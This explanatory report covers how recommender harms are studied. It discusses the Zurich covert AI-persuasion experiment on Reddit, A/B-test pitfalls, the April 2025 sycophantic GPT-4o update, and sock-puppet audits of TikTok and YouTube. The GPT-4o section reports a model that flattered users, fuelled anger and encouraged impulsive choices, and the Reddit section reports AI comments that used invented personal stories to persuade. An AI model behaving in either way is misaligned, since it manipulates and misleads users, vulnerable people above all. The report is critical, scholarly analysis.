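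Personalised replies won deltas 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones 9%, against about 3% for comments by human users. The gap between AI and humans is less certain than it looks because the team randomised posts among the three kinds of AI reply but not between AI and human commenters. It also had to discard 583 of its 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. A delta records an immediate concession, not necessarily a lasting change of mind, and some of the persuasive effect may have come from the invented life stories.

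A later experiment suggests that hidden persuasion may have little effect on people who have not asked for a debate. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their attitudes had shifted by only 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

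The Reddit experiment had some oversight, but it was weak. According to Swissinfo, the university's ethics committee had called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to obey Reddit's rules. The advice was not binding. The university says responsibility lies with the researchers because the lead researcher left before the experiment began. According to the moderators, it still issued a formal warning to the principal investigator, but described the study's risks as minimal.

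Reddit disagreed about the risks, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company pursued legal demands against the researchers and that they decided not to publish. The researchers had at first argued that the topic's importance to society justified breaking the rules, but they later apologised.

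The Zurich experiment also harmed the forum itself. Its members argue in good faith because they believe the people they are talking to mean what they say, and that trust is hard to restore. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without experimenting on unwitting people, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This is only a partial substitute, because old discussions can't show how people respond to a new argument. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias condemn the Zurich experiment but defend open experiments of public value.

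### How a good average can hide harm

A test can treat its participants decently and still lead to a bad decision. Most A/B tests end in a comparison of averages, and the simplest launch rule is to release the new version if the average goes up. Suppose a change makes an app 2% better for 99% of its users and 50% worse for the other 1%, on some measure of how much good it does them. If everyone starts from the same level, the average change is

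0.99 × 2% − 0.01 × 50% = 1.98% − 0.5% = +1.48%

The rule approves the change. On a platform with 100 million users, a million people are now half as well off as before.

Engagement metrics can make this worse because they may count harm as a benefit. Suppose a second change leaves 99% of users unaffected but makes the other 1% use the app compulsively, raising their time on it by 150%. Average time goes up by 1.5%. A company that looked only at the average would see almost the same figure in both cases and consider it a good result.

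The company cannot look up which users a new version made worse off, because each user receives only one version and nobody knows how that user would have fared with the other. It can compare teenagers in one group with teenagers in the other, or the unhappiest 1% of each group. These comparisons help if the company has collected the right data and the sample is large enough to reveal a small effect. They help less if the harmed users share no trait that the platform records.

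A short test can also mislead. Notifications might bring people back every day for two weeks but wear them out within six months. If the test lasts only two weeks, the company sees the extra visits and launches before anyone quits. A holdout group, which keeps the old version long after other users get the new one, can reveal slower effects, and Twitter maintained one for years. But most users already have the change by the time these effects appear, so a holdout group often detects harm too late to prevent it.

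### When the two groups affect each other

A/B tests also assume that a user's experience doesn't depend on which version other users receive. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. For example, a user in the control group might read angry posts by a friend in the treatment group.

Recommenders add a less obvious route, because both versions usually learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. If Y stands for the average outcome, a company wants to know

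Y(new version, data from the new version) − Y(old version, data from the old version)

but an ordinary test measures

Y(new version, mixed data) − Y(old version, mixed data)

Suppose the new version would raise the share of distressing videos in feeds from 2% to 6% if everyone had it. During the test, its users watch a lot of these videos, which makes the videos look popular in the shared data, so the old version begins to recommend them too. The treatment group might then see 5% and the control group 3%. The company would measure a rise of two percentage points when the true figure is four. It would also have sent more distressing videos to a control group it believed was unaffected.

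Brennan and colleagues found signs of such leakage in a test on a large commercial recommender. Some countries got a new version that promoted recently published material, while others kept the old version. Among the countries with the old version, engagement with the promoted material was higher in those where people's past viewing was similar to that in countries with the new version.

The company can reduce the problem in several ways, each with a drawback. It can train each version only on data from the users who see that version, but recommenders work less well with less data, and the smaller group may suffer more. It can also divide the videos between the groups, which leaves each version with fewer videos to recommend. Or it can sort users with similar habits into clusters and assign each whole cluster to one version. If the company draws the clusters well, each version then learns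 mostly from its own users.

### The sleep reminders that kept people awake

Shared learning and delayed effects both matter in the sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues on a Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. The platform asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. It presented the campaign as a way to support users' well-being.

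From 29 April to 6 May 2022, a random 10% of registered users formed the treatment group. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small bonus to the ranking score of reminder videos for these users. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user once one reminder had appeared. The campaign therefore altered at most one of the roughly 400 recommendations a typical user receives in a day. The researchers analysed 100,000 users from each group.

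In the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These are intention-to-treat effects, meaning they compare people by assigned group, whether or not they received a reminder. Only 18.48% of the treatment group received one, compared with 2.26% of the control group.

Luo and colleagues also estimated that reminders raised late-night use by 93% among people who received one because of their assignment. They divided the difference in use by the difference in exposure, about 16 percentage points. This method assumes that assignment affected use only through the reminders. The 93% is relative to the average user's late-night use, but people who are on the app at 3 a.m. presumably already use it more at night, so the rise relative to their own habits was probably smaller.

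The effect outlasted the campaign. Total use stayed about 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded, and late-night use stayed 3.6% to 6.9% higher for all eight weeks of follow-up. A company that checked only whether the reminders reached people would have called the campaign a success. If it had measured use only during the campaign week, it would have seen the increase but not how long it lasted.

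The researchers' explanation is that the campaign broke the feedback loop that had kept celebrity material scarce in some users' feeds. These users responded to the reminders, and the recommender adjusted their feeds accordingly. Several findings support this account:

- Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no change, and neither did the viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change did not touch.
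- Feeds shifted towards subjects that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see, such as games, anime and sport, and away from books and current affairs. The shift continued after the bonus had ended.
- Users became more likely to watch what the app recommended in almost every category, which suggests that the system was also choosing better videos within each one.

Luo and colleagues consider several other explanations. The novelty of the reminders should have worn off quickly. If the videos had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, people should have become more willing to watch mainly related subjects, but their willingness rose for all subjects. The researchers cannot entirely rule out that friendly celebrities made people like the whole platform more, although use of live streams did not change, which is evidence against this explanation.

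The explanation is plausible, but parts of it remain uncertain. Celebrity entertainment made up about 2% of recommendations, and that share grew by only 1.5% in relative terms, far less than the share of games did. Even allowing for the many users who received no reminder, this change is tiny compared with a 15% rise in late-night use. Most of the effect would have to come from better choices within categories, which the researchers inferred from behaviour rather than observed directly. They also expected the feeds of users with a moderate history of celebrity videos to change most. The estimates fit this prediction, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

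If interference affected the results, it probably made the measured effects too small, since the control group's feeds may have picked up some of what the system learned from the treatment group. The researchers measured time on the app, not sleep or well-being, so it is unknown how much harm the extra use did. The experiment also partly supports the defence of A/B tests, because if the platform had sent the reminders to everyone, it would have had no control group to show that the reminders were keeping people up.

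### The flattering version of ChatGPT

The same launch procedure can fail for products other than feeds. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The weights on these signals matter much as the weights in a feed's ranking score do. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which sometimes reward agreement. Each change in the update had looked beneficial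 by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

The new version of ChatGPT did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations. OpenAI then tested it on a small number of users in an A/B test that compared their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports, citing four employees, that they were also more likely to come back every day.

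Some expert testers, however, had said that the model felt slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. OpenAI's launch process had no test that measured sycophancy and could have supported this impression. The company launched the model because users had responded well to it, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

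OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to a compliment that encourages a business plan, and that rating won't record any regret the user feels about the plan a month later.

It is hard to establish how much damage the update did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. But the withdrawn version was available for only a few days, and these cases are not confined to it. OpenAI went back to a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. A crisis during a conversation also does not prove that the conversation caused it.

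The case does show how small a share of users a vulnerable group can be. After releasing a successor model in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. If an update made the product far worse for all of them, the average rating across all users would barely change.

In response, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence against the model came from proxy measures or testers' judgement. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let some users volunteer to try new versions before release.

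### Safeguards and their use

Writers on the ethics of A/B testing have borrowed four principles from the medical ethics of philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Autonomy requires meaningful consent and a way to leave. Fairness requires a company to check whether a change treats some groups worse than others. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, with extra protection for vulnerable people, and beneficence means benefiting users.

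The principles can conflict. Keeping teenagers out of a risky test protects them while it runs, but if the company then launches the change for all ages, teenagers receive something that nobody has tested on people like them. It may be safer to include some teenagers in the test, with close monitoring and consent from them and their parents, or not to launch the change for teenagers.

For day-to-day decisions, companies need harm metrics, measures that must not get worse however much engagement improves. The launch rule for such a metric has to be stricter than "no statistically significant harm". Suppose a company will tolerate a rise of at most 0.1 percentage points in the share of teenagers who use its platform after midnight. The estimated rise in a test is 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.1 to 0.2. The harm is not statistically significant, but the data are compatible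 with a rise of twice the limit. A cautious company would wait to launch until the whole interval lay below 0.1.

A stopping rule protects people while the test is running. The company decides in advance how bad a result must be to end the test early. Checking every day increases the chance of a false alarm, so the rule has to account for repeated checks. Even so, it makes sense to stop a test on weaker evidence of harm than one would want before announcing that a product is dangerous, because stopping a harmless test delays the company somewhat, which is less serious than continuing to harm users.

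Companies sometimes use A/B tests to measure harm. *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (Knott, Pedreschi et al., 2024) cites an Instagram test in which hiding like counts on posts reduced users' scores for negative social comparison by 2%. Microsoft and Meta have also set up internal boards to review research, although a board of employees may find it hard to stop a profitable experiment. Adding outside members and publishing decisions would make these boards more independent but somewhat slower.

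There is less evidence that such safeguards change decisions. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, validated users less, and outside experts judged it safer, but some users complained that it was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The company had new tests for harm, but its incentive to increase use was as strong as before.

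Knott and colleagues doubt that platforms will search thoroughly for harms while they depend on advertising. They propose that the EU let vetted outside researchers run A/B tests on the largest platforms under the DSA. A new test would begin in a simulation without real users, move to the company's own evaluators, and reach the public only if those stages went well. Users would have to give explicit consent, and every test would first need an ethics review, as in medical trials.

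Test accounts can reveal a good deal about what a feed delivers, so Knott and colleagues overstate their case when they say that nobody can assess a platform's risks without controlled experiments. Their argument is much stronger for a feed's effects on people. Explicit consent would bring back the problem of unrepresentative volunteers, and a small test could not show what happens when a whole society uses a changed feed. Knott and colleagues also want researchers to be allowed to reanalyse the logs of tests that platforms have already run, which would expose no user to a new experiment and might uncover harms that the companies' own metrics had missed.

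## Testing a recommender with automated accounts

Outsiders cannot run A/B tests on a platform's users, so auditors approximate them with sock puppets, which are accounts they create to imitate users. The auditor sets up two groups of accounts that differ in one respect, such as the political videos they have watched, and compares what the platform recommends to each. Most of the effort goes into making the groups alike in everything else.

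*Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used automated accounts to test whether TikTok treated supporters of the two main American parties equally. TikTok suits this method because the recommender selects the next video in its "For You" feed. On YouTube, people usually choose from several suggestions, so what they watch reflects their own choices as well as the recommendations.

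### The procedure, step by step

The auditor starts with a hypothesis that data could contradict. "TikTok is biased" is too vague, because a feed that shows Republicans mostly Republican videos may only reflect what they watch. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines bias as a difference between the two parties' accounts in how often they receive partisan recommendations. By this definition, a feed can be very one-sided without being biased, as long as it is equally one-sided for both parties. The researchers registered their plan before they analysed the data, though only shortly before data collection ended. Registering a plan before the analysis makes it harder to choose whichever definition gives a striking result.

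Every week from late April to early November 2024, the team opened 21 new matched accounts. Nine were to be trained as Democratic and nine as Republican, with three of each in New York (a Democratic state), Texas (a Republican state) and Georgia (a swing state). The other three, all in Georgia, received no political training, to show what TikTok recommends to someone with no known interest in politics.

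The team describes its precautions in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. All the phones were the same Samsung model, so the device could not explain a difference in results. Each phone reported a false GPS position and connected through a server that the team ran itself, since TikTok might recognise the addresses of commercial services that disguise a user's location. The researchers factory-reset every phone after each week so that no trace of one account could affect the next.

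To give each partisan account a political history, the team had it watch up to 400 videos in one day from channels aligned with its party. They matched the two parties' channels by numbers of followers and likes so that the groups of accounts would not also differ in the popularity of the channels they watched. The match was imperfect because the Republican channels more often belonged to independent creators and the Democratic ones to officeholders. Two Republican channels also disappeared during the study, and the team had to replace them.

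For the next six days, the accounts scrolled through the "For You" feed and recorded the videos they were shown. They watched ten videos at a time and then paused for an hour to avoid TikTok's bot detection. All of them watched whatever TikTok showed them, so differences in behaviour cannot explain differences between the feeds. This control makes the test less realistic, because a committed Democrat would presumably swipe past many attacks on Democrats, and TikTok would learn from the swipes.

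Recommendations also vary for reasons unrelated to an account's politics. New videos appear constantly, and the platform's own A/B tests may put two identical accounts on different versions of the recommender. To account for this, Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand (2024), in *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems*, ran several identical accounts from one location within seconds of each other. The differences among identical accounts show how much recommendations vary even when the accounts do not, and a difference between groups counts as an effect only if it is larger than that.

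The TikTok team paired a Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and compared only as many videos as both had watched. If one account watched 700 videos and its partner failed after 400, the team compared the first 400 from each. It excluded pairs with fewer than 150 videos per account. These rules, bot detection and lost internet connections removed 244 of the 567 attempted runs, leaving 323. The Texas phones were offline for weeks in late July and August, when Kamala Harris replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate.

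The surviving accounts watched more than 280,000 recommended videos, too many for people to label. Hashtags are a poor guide to partisanship, because "#trump" is among the six most common hashtags on Democratic-aligned channels. Three language models therefore classified the videos from their transcripts, voting on whether each was political and, if so, whether it was for or against either party. The team checked the results against human labels. In the 2025 version, only about a quarter of the recommended videos had an English transcript, which left roughly 230 classifiable videos per account, not all of them political. The researchers found no significant difference in partisan mix between these videos and a large sample of those without transcripts, but the method misses politics conveyed by pictures, tone of voice or another language.

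### What the TikTok accounts saw

The last step is to compare the groups. Ibrahim and colleagues found that Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content favourable to their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more content favourable to the other side.

Most of this cross-party content attacked Democrats rather than praising Republicans. Democratic accounts saw anti-Democratic material 14.2% of the time, while Republican accounts saw anti-Republican material 5.8% of the time. (The 7.5% is presumably a difference in percentage points, since the first rate is more than double the second.) Attacks outnumbered supportive videos on both sides, which fits the evidence from Twitter that engagement ranking favours angry political posts.

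The skew was concentrated among Republican channels with a large reach and in a few subjects. The recommender showed Democratic accounts opposing views mainly on immigration, crime and foreign policy, and showed Republican accounts opposing views mainly on abortion.

The audit compares two groups with each other, so it cannot show whether TikTok gave Republicans too much content from their own side or Democrats too little. The answer depends on the baseline an auditor chooses. The accounts were also only a week old when each run ended, and a feed may look quite different after a year of use.

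### Other explanations, and the question of intent

If Republican videos attract more likes and shares, a recommender with no political leaning would spread them further. To test whether this explained the skew, the team used likes, comments, shares and follower counts to build 48 models of what the accounts would have seen if engagement alone had produced the difference. The actual skew was well above the prediction in every model. In a regression that controlled for engagement, anti-Democratic videos also contributed more than any other kind to cross-party recommendations.

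This is good evidence against the simplest version of the popularity explanation, but the models could use only publicly visible engagement. Like counts don't measure how long people watched, or how a particular kind of user is likely to react. If viewers watched attacks on Democrats for longer without liking them more often, an engagement-based recommender could promote those attacks and the reason would not show up in the models. Adjusting for likes may also cause an error in the other direction by removing some of the recommender's own contribution to the skew, since videos collect likes partly because TikTok recommends them.

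The supply of videos is harder to account for. It may be easier for TikTok to find similar videos for an account trained on independent creators than for one trained on senators, because more such videos exist. The president was also a Democrat throughout the campaign, so a recommender that favoured attacks on whoever was in office would have shown more anti-Democratic content even if it did not prefer Republicans. Data from one election cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

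The researchers also surveyed 1,008 American TikTok users. Republicans were more likely to report seeing positive content about their own side, particularly pro-Trump content, while Democrats reported no similar pattern for their side. This makes it less likely that the skew is an artefact of the automated accounts. The survey is weaker evidence that the recommender causes the skew, because real users also choose whom to follow and which videos to finish, and may not remember their feeds accurately.

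A skew in the output does not show that anyone at TikTok intended it. An engineer could have deliberately boosted Republican videos. A ranking formula designed without considering politics could have favoured content that makes people angry, at a time when more of that content attacked Democrats. Or the recommender could have found more good matches for one group because creators had made more videos that suited it. All three would produce much the same results on the audit phones. The researchers accept that they cannot tell deliberate design from a side effect of how the system responds to the available videos. Telling them apart would take evidence from inside the company.

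The team had planned to continue the audit until after the inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok stepped up its bot detection after 11 November and the accounts stopped working. The study therefore has no data on whether the skew outlasted the campaign. Platforms have good reasons to remove bots, which also spread spam and propaganda, but the same defences let them stop an audit.

### Two audits of YouTube that point in opposite directions

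Careful audits can disagree, so it helps to compare them before drawing conclusions from one. In 2023, two teams published sock-puppet audits of YouTube's political recommendations in the United States. One reported signs of a right-wing bias and the other a left-wing bias.

*Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) tested whether YouTube steers partisan users towards videos that match their politics, and then towards more extreme or problematic ones. The researchers gave each of 100,000 sock puppets one of five ideologies, from very left to very right, by having it watch 100 videos for 30 seconds each. They then recorded each sock puppet's homepage and followed its "up next" recommendations for 20 steps.

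To place a video on the political scale, the team looked at who had shared it on Twitter and which well-known partisan figures those people followed:

slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

Here R is the number of right-wing figures followed and L the number of left-wing ones. With 15 right-wing and 5 left-wing figures, the slant is (15 − 5) ÷ (15 + 5) = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1. The team classed that as "right", and anything 0.6 or above as "very right".

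The homepages mostly matched the accounts' politics. The top recommendation was very left for 58% of very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of very-right ones. Along the trail, the proportion of very-right videos recommended to very-right accounts grew, ending 37% higher than at the start, while the proportion of matching videos for very-left accounts stayed about the same. But the videos barely became more extreme. The average slant of matching videos moved from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. A rabbit hole is a feed that narrows towards one kind of content as the user interacts with it. These results are poor evidence for a rabbit hole that leads to ever more extreme views.

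More worryingly, the share of recommendations from 4,150 channels that earlier researchers had classed as conspiratorial, radical or otherwise problematic rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth. A 2% chance at each of 20 steps adds up to a 33% chance of at least one such video. In the audit, 36% of accounts came across at least one, ranging from 32% of left and centre accounts to 40% of very-right ones.

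That difference between left and right is partly due to the list. Most of its channels lean right, so an account that is shown more right-wing videos of any kind will probably be shown more from the listed channels. The list's categories are also very broad, ranging from white nationalism and the QAnon conspiracy theory to "Socialist". But Haroon and colleagues have other evidence of a rightward tilt. They trained just over thirty accounts on equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos, with some from the centre, and the accounts' homepages then leaned heavily to the right.

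*YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2023), by the group that later audited TikTok, examines how quickly YouTube adapts when a user's politics change. Each of the 360 accounts watched 30 videos from one of six political classes and then, in most cases, 30 from a different class. After every video, the team recorded the top 20 recommendations on the homepage. An account "escaped" its old class once the new class made up a larger share of its recommendations and continued to do so.

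Accounts with a far-right history needed two far-left videos to escape far-right recommendations, while accounts with a far-left history needed 29 far-right videos to escape far-left ones. Right-wing accounts switched to the left after one video, but left-wing accounts had not switched to the right after 30. Only 3% of the recommendations to brand-new accounts were in YouTube's "News & Politics" category, but of those, 42% were left-wing and 6% right-wing. In the final stage, when the accounts watched the top recommendation each time, they tended to drift back to the centre from both extremes.

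The designs differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Audit with 100,000 accounts | Audit with 360 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do recommendations match, and then intensify, a user's politics? | How easily does a feed move from one political class to another? |
| Type of account | Automated browsers | Google accounts on 36 phones |
| Training | 100 videos, for 30 seconds each | 30 videos of mixed length, then 30 more, usually from another class |
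| Recommendations recorded | Homepage once, then a trail of "up next" videos | Homepage after every video |
| Political labels | One per video, based on who shared it on Twitter | Taken from earlier classifications of channels |
| Reported tilt | Right | Left |

Some of the findings are compatible because they concern different user behaviour. YouTube could send right-wing users who follow "up next" suggestions to more right-wing videos, while also quickly changing the homepage for those who start watching something else. The two audits also largely agree on extremism, since neither found that YouTube pulls users strongly towards the political extremes.

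The labels may explain some of the remaining asymmetry. Ibrahim and colleagues used a classification that labelled late-night talk shows on YouTube as left-wing, and these shows made up a good part of what left-wing accounts received. An account that watches right-wing videos but still gets popular comedy clips would count as stuck on the left, although YouTube might be recommending the clips only because they are popular. The researchers still found the asymmetry after adjusting for the number of videos in each class, and found it again for the two extremes when they repeated the experiment six months later.

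They also tested whether YouTube might be avoiding misinformation rather than right-wing content. They compared video titles and transcripts with 17,689 headlines that fact-checkers had rated false or unfounded. Even with the looser of two thresholds, only about 0.05% of videos matched, and the matches were not markedly concentrated in any class. This test is rather weak, because a video can mislead without resembling a fact-checked headline, and a video that debunks a false headline may resemble it closely.

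The two audits may still contradict each other about users who have taken no side. In one, accounts with a balanced history saw mostly right-wing homepages. In the other, accounts with no history saw far more left-wing than right-wing news. The recommender may treat a balanced history differently from no history, or YouTube may have changed the recommender between the two studies. To find out whether the results conflict, researchers would have to run both designs at the same time and label all the videos in the same way.

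### How much the design itself matters

The two YouTube teams made many choices that were unrelated to politics, such as how long to watch each video. Chandio and colleagues tested whether such choices affect what an audit finds. They trained some accounts on 32 mainstream videos (averaging 5.9 million views) and others on 32 niche videos (averaging 25,000 views) about the same topics, including climate change and the flat-earth theory. Each account then watched one mainstream or niche video on an unrelated topic and followed the recommendations from it for ten steps.

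The one starting video mattered more than the 32 training videos. Changing it shifted the average popularity of the recommended videos by 1.5 to 2.9 million views, beyond the variation among identical accounts. Changing the whole training set shifted it by only 0.8 to 1.8 million. The starting video usually had a larger effect on subject matter too. YouTube appears to give a lot of weight to whatever a user watched last, so an audit may mistake a reaction to one recent video for an effect of the user's long-term interests.

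This affects how to read both 2023 audits. Haroon and colleagues started each trail from a randomly selected training video, so their trails reflect the starting videos as well as the histories. In the 360-account audit, heavy weighting of recent videos could explain why some accounts escaped after one or two videos, but not why others needed 29, unless recent left-wing videos count for more than recent right-wing ones.

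Audits of the same recommender could also produce very different descriptions of it depending on how many recommendations they follow in a row. Suggestions made after the starting video averaged 13.7 million views, compared with 6 million at the tenth step, and the later ones came from a narrower range of channels.

Some shortcuts did little harm:

- Accounts that stayed logged out but kept YouTube's cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a browser, got much the same recommendations as logged-in accounts. This saves the auditor from finding a phone number for every account.
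- Watching only 10% of each video made no detectable difference compared with longer viewing.
- Loading a recommended video by its address worked as well as programming a mouse click.
- Clearing an account's watch history seemed to remove most of the effect of its training, so auditors may be able to reuse accounts, although Google might still keep data that an outsider cannot see.

The tests that found no detectable difference could have missed a real one, because most of them compared only four sets of recommendations per setting. For watching half of each video rather than a quarter, the 95% confidence interval ran from a decrease of 3.5 million views to an increase of 1.5 million. The true effect could therefore be as large as that of the starting video. The results may also not apply to other platforms. On TikTok, a few extra seconds of viewing can signal interest, so an auditor who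 cut every video short might get quite different recommendations from one who watched longer.

### Accounts driven by language models

The accounts in these audits follow simple scripts. They watch everything or choose videos by position on the page, regardless of content. A language model can choose videos based on what they are about, so the account can behave more like a person with particular interests.

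KInIT, a Slovak research institute, built such a system in its AI-Auditology project to audit TikTok and YouTube Shorts, and describes it in *Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026). When a video appears, one program transcribes the speech and a language model (GPT-4.1 in the TikTok study of polarising topics) labels the topic and stance. Fixed rules, not the model, determine how the account responds. If the video matches the account's assigned interest, the account watches it to the end, likes it and bookmarks it. Otherwise it swipes on after a second or two. The system has to work quickly because TikTok treats several seconds spent on a 15-second video as a sign of interest.

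In that study, the accounts simulated an interest in one side of a controversy, such as vaccines, flat-earth theories or US politics, and some also simulated an interest in cooking, a neutral topic. TikTok quickly recommended more videos that matched these interests. It steered accounts away from the topics associated with misinformation and towards cooking, but reinforced an interest in US politics. A script that watched every video could not have shown this, because the result depends on the account accepting some videos and rejecting others.

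To check the labels, the researchers classified 350 videos by hand. The model's labels matched theirs on topic for 95% to 98% of videos, and on stance for 90% to 100%. These are good results, but the stance figures come from only 50 videos per topic, so 90% means five mistakes. The researchers also found the videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", which probably made them easier to classify than the average item in a feed. In a separate audit of advertising to minors, the feeds of the politics accounts filled up with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics. The model labelled some of these badly, and even the human annotators struggled, so KInIT dropped politics from the analysis.

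Agreement on labels shows that the model can recognise an anti-vaccine video, but it doesn't show that a person who opposes vaccines would like and bookmark every one. Accounts that do this may be better evidence of how extreme a recommender's suggestions can get than of what it usually suggests.

The added cost includes computing and human labor. An audit on the scale of the TikTok election study would need more than 280,000 transcriptions and labels while the accounts were running, and a larger model would be more expensive and too slow. KInIT could not fully automate account creation, because platforms ask for phone numbers and set puzzles designed to stop bots. The researchers also check a random sample of the labels after each audit, and improve the model or its instructions if accuracy falls below a threshold such as 90%.

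In *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues give the language model a larger role. Each of their accounts has a detailed persona based on real US survey data, and the model reasons about how that person would react to each post. This is meant to separate the effect of who users are from the effect of how they behave, which are correlated among real people. If older users see more news, the platform may be responding to their age or to their clicks on news. With artificial users, an auditor can in principle give two accounts the same persona but different stated ages, and see whether the feeds differ. Ordinary sock puppets also allow this comparison, but only with very simple behaviour.

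Survey data make a persona's opinions realistic, but they contain little information about how long such a person would watch a video that annoys them. A language model has to estimate this, and its estimates may reflect stereotypes. If it overestimates how much conservatives enjoy angry videos, the conservative accounts will watch too many of them, and the platform will respond with angrier feeds than real conservatives receive. An auditor can avoid this problem by having bots replay the recorded viewing histories of real users.

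## Measuring what real users are shown and what they choose

Automated accounts show what a recommender would suggest to an invented user. Whether real people are harmed depends on what they see, which is partly their own choice. Someone watching a racist video on YouTube may have clicked on a recommendation, followed a link from another site, or subscribed to the channel years ago.

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of a news app, separates what users say they prefer, what the app shows them and what they click on. The researchers had the app's own logs, which are not public. Researchers without such logs have to get their data from users. They can ask volunteers to install a browser extension or donate a copy of their platform records, or they can use a browsing panel, a group of people who let a research company track their web use.

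### Volunteers who report bad recommendations

The Mozilla Foundation built a browser extension, RegretsReporter, that let YouTube users report videos they wished they had not watched. According to the foundation's *YouTube Regrets Report*, 37,380 volunteers joined, and they flagged 3,362 videos from 91 countries between July 2020 and May 2021.

In *YouTube Regrets*, Mozilla deliberately avoided a strict definition of "regret" so that people could report whatever troubled them. This helps find harms that nobody thought to look for, and the reports ranged from Covid scares to grossly unsuitable "children's" cartoons. But it also makes the reports hard to count, because two people may disagree about whether the same video is regrettable. People who volunteered for a campaign about bad recommendations were presumably more suspicious of YouTube than most users, yet they flagged fewer than one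 video for every ten volunteers. Nobody knows how many bad videos they saw without reporting them.

The Mac Observer's *YouTube Regrets* gives Mozilla's best-known figure, that 71% of reported regrets concerned videos YouTube had recommended. YouTube has said that recommendations account for 70% of all watch time, so we would expect recommended videos to make up roughly 70% of regrets even if they were no worse than others. This comparison is rough because watch time is not the same as the number of videos. An auditor needs to compare how often people regret recommended videos with how often they regret videos they found themselves.

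The Daily Dot reports that Mozilla found the rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English is not the primary language. Weaker moderation in other languages could explain this, but so could differences between the people who volunteered in each country.

### Donated records

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In a data donation study, a participant requests this copy in the app, waits a few days for it, and uploads it to the researchers' website. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that deletes direct messages, profile details and other identifying data before anything leaves the participant's device.

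The file covers phone use as well as the period before the person joined the study, when they had no reason to change their behavior for the researchers. TikTok's history is a good record of exposure because it includes even the videos the user quickly swiped away. YouTube's watch history is less informative about exposure because it leaves out the suggestions a user ignored.

The Washington Post assembled one of the largest recent collections, gathering histories from 1,100 TikTok users and building a database of about 15 million videos, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Spending hours on TikTok?*. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) reports that light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 over five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. If the Post sorted people by their use at the start, it may have caught the light users in a quiet week, which would explain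 some of their increase. However, the same effect should have lowered the heavy users' time, which didn't fall. The Post's analysis of nearly 900 histories also found that TikTok favoured mental health content over many other topics, including politics and cats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

Zannettou and colleagues found a similar increase among 347 TikTok users who donated records of 9.2 million views. Their daily time on the app doubled after 80 days. But the share of videos they watched to the end stayed at about 45%, so they were watching more without finding the average video more absorbing. Part of the increase may be due to the sample, since people who soon quit TikTok were unlikely to donate their data.

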